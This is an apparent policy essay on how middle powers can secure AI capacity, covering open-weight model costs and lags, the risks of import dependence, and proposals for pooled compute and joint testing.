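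The largest models need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up for running it with at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the price per chip of Schwarz's German campus, 64 chips would cost about €8 million. That many chips might be enough for a few ministries, but a whole population would need far more.

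The state also takes over the security, updates and legal compliance that a supplier would otherwise handle, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out. It also can't rebuild the model from scratch. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A downloaded model therefore gives a state access and a fallback, and some skill if its own engineers adapt the model, but no say in what the developer builds next.

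### How far behind are open-weight models?

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, matched each open-weight release with the first public closed model to reach the same benchmark score. Most open-weight models were two to six months behind when their weights came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind at release. The gap keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

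Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September. The blueprint's table gives a lag of more than six months, which now looks too high for the best open-weight models.

But these averages may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A government that can afford only one chip is also further behind than the headline figure suggests. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader, compared with 10 points below for the best that fits on one server.

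A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

### What if the releases stop?

Developers can become less open, and some already have. According to @IT, the research firm RedMonk found that Moonshot had tightened its terms for Kimi K3 and that Alibaba had restricted commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max. Meta moved from open-weight models to a closed one. Developers are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

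Governments could also intervene. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that the United States might encourage open releases up to a capability threshold and protect anything more advanced as a national security asset. In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House hinted it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Many technology companies objected. Such a ban could affect other countries too, because a ministry abroad that runs a Chinese model on an American company's cloud might have to move it.

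China might also stop the releases. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks Beijing allows them mainly because it underestimates the risks, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He works for a competitor of the Chinese labs, but if he is right, one serious incident could change Chinese policy.

None of this would disable a copy that a state had already saved. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a website to keep offering them. But if all releases stopped today, a saved model that is now four months behind would be 16 months behind in a year.

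Open-weight models make pooled development harder to justify, but they strengthen the case for pooling compute and evaluation. States that can't each afford 64 chips can share them, and a joint testing body could look for hidden faults in a foreign model before any member relies on it.

### Pooling only what needs scale

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool large training runs, some research, computing infrastructure, testing and selected datasets. National governments and companies would keep control of applications, languages and deployment. For example, Japanese and German railways could each adapt the same model to their own trains.

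Brookings thinks the best opportunities are in places such as power grids, hospitals and ports, where buyers care who controls a system and may pay more for one they trust. Members would make binding promises to buy from one another's companies. A South Korean developer could then borrow against expected orders from European hospitals, and the hospitals' use of its product would help the developer improve it.

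This division of labour should preserve more skill than a single central laboratory. It would still be expensive, because the members would be sharing the most costly parts. Brookings expects the effort to need several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits that the most plausible European and national funding would supply only tens of billions. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings sees as a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on an American supplier. The project will also face strong competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

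In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) propose pooling much less. They want states to govern AI mainly through rules, backed by just enough shared hardware to make those rules credible and dependence reversible. They compare the hardware to a spare wheel, which gets a driver to the next exit but isn't meant for the whole journey.

Six of their seven mechanisms are forms of governance:

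- building legal requirements into software and public contracts
- controlling which models may process which data
- testing models independently
- agreeing terms for moving data across borders
- tracking the risks that build up when organisations deploy AI faster than they can test it
- using a large joint market to make suppliers comply

The seventh is pooled compute. Suppose a government bars foreign-run models from handling patient records. If its hospitals had no other machines, they could move that work to a shared one rather than stop using AI for those records or ignore the rule.

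García-Herrero and Dutta also scored seven economies on these mechanisms and on 11 layers of AI production. The EU is a leader on five of the seven mechanisms but has one of the two lowest ratings on nine of the 11 layers. Taiwan leads in chipmaking and has the lowest rating on every mechanism. García-Herrero and Dutta conclude that a coalition could combine European rules, Taiwanese chipmaking, South Korean memory chips, and Japanese and Indian experience in managing data.

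The spare wheel is appealing, but its usefulness depends on its size, which García-Herrero and Dutta don't specify. A modest cluster might be enough for another interruption as short as the one in June, but it would be much less adequate in a two-year dispute. The shared machine might also protect the coalition as a whole better than it protects each member, because a member in a dispute with the host state could lose both its foreign supplier and the spare. García-Herrero and Dutta also don't resolve the problem that a member with enough compute of its own may stop sharing it while still benefiting from the coalition's market power.

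### Leicht's case for negotiated imports

Leicht thinks middle powers need frontier AI but can't build it, so they should negotiate to import it. He prefers a "compute for access" arrangement, in which a state supports data centre construction. In return, the developer signs a long-term agreement that guarantees capabilities for the government and sets terms for sales to the country's companies. He considers ordinary subscriptions too unstable because developers keep changing their prices and products.

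Leicht separates three dangers because they have different remedies. If a supplier raises its prices, the customer needs software that lets it switch models easily. If a supplier runs short of computing power and serves someone else first, the customer needs several suppliers in different places and perhaps some domestic compute. If a supplier cuts the customer off completely, the customer needs secure data centres at home for its most sensitive work and access to a developer in a friendly country. He suggests that European allies could treat Mistral as a joint fallback.

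So even this case for imports includes a small pool. It would cost much less than a new frontier laboratory, since Mistral already exists. But unless the allies had firm rights, Mistral could serve France first in a crisis.

Leicht worries that governments will protect a second-best developer by making everyone use its products. He complains, for example, that French officials waste time at the start of meetings on a poor domestic substitute for Zoom. He would give such companies limited support that doesn't hinder imports. That condition is reasonable, though a company with few customers in normal times may be weak when its allies suddenly need it.

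Leicht also calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June withdrawal suggests that shorter interruptions are more plausible, since Washington caused one without a wider break with its allies. The agreement between Britain and the United States that he considers closest to his model has stalled. A state that relies on such a deal still needs AI systems it can run if the deal fails.

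### What could pooling improve for different states?

The answers below are judgements. They compare pooling with the best mix of other routes open to each kind of state.

| Part of capacity | Large middle power with an AI firm | Small rich state | Poorer state with little compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say | Little gain, and some loss of control over its firm | Large gain, if members set market rules together | Some gain, if votes don't simply follow payments |
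| Access | Gain for very large training runs | Gain for large jobs, since it can buy smaller machines | Large gain |
| Skill | Gain from joint testing, but a loss if the pool absorbs the firm | Gain from joint testing and staff exchanges | Large gain, if its own people help run the machines |
| Fallback | Gain, if partners help keep the firm alive | Little gain over its own chips and saved models | Some gain, if part of the equipment is at home |

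France is an example of the first kind. Through Mistral, it can already build models without a pool, though not at the frontier. Partners could help pay for training and give Mistral more customers, but France would have to promise them service in return. Chatham House notes that France and Canada could support their own companies while taking part in joint projects. Merging Mistral into a new laboratory would be much riskier.

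A small rich state such as Norway or Singapore can buy enough chips to run open-weight models for its essential services. Its market is small, so joint rules could greatly increase its influence. Sharing testing would also help, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation and operator training cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Singapore's leading role in the joint tests suggests that a small state can earn influence through skill. Such a state would still be wise to keep its emergency machines at home.

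Poorer states have fewer alternatives. Only 32 countries have data centres designed for AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract an AI data centre with foreign partners, but it will depend on their hardware and platforms. The institute recommends small models that suit local needs, and some of these need little hardware. Inkling-Small, for example, is an American open-weight model that fits on a single advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

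Ten such states could buy the 64 chips for Kimi K3 together, with each paying about €800,000, plus electricity and staff. Dividing the chips would give each state six or seven, too few for Mozilla's set-up, but if they took turns, each could use the whole cluster for more than two hours a day. Each could also keep one chip and a small model at home, so that a dispute with the host would leave it with a worse service instead of none.
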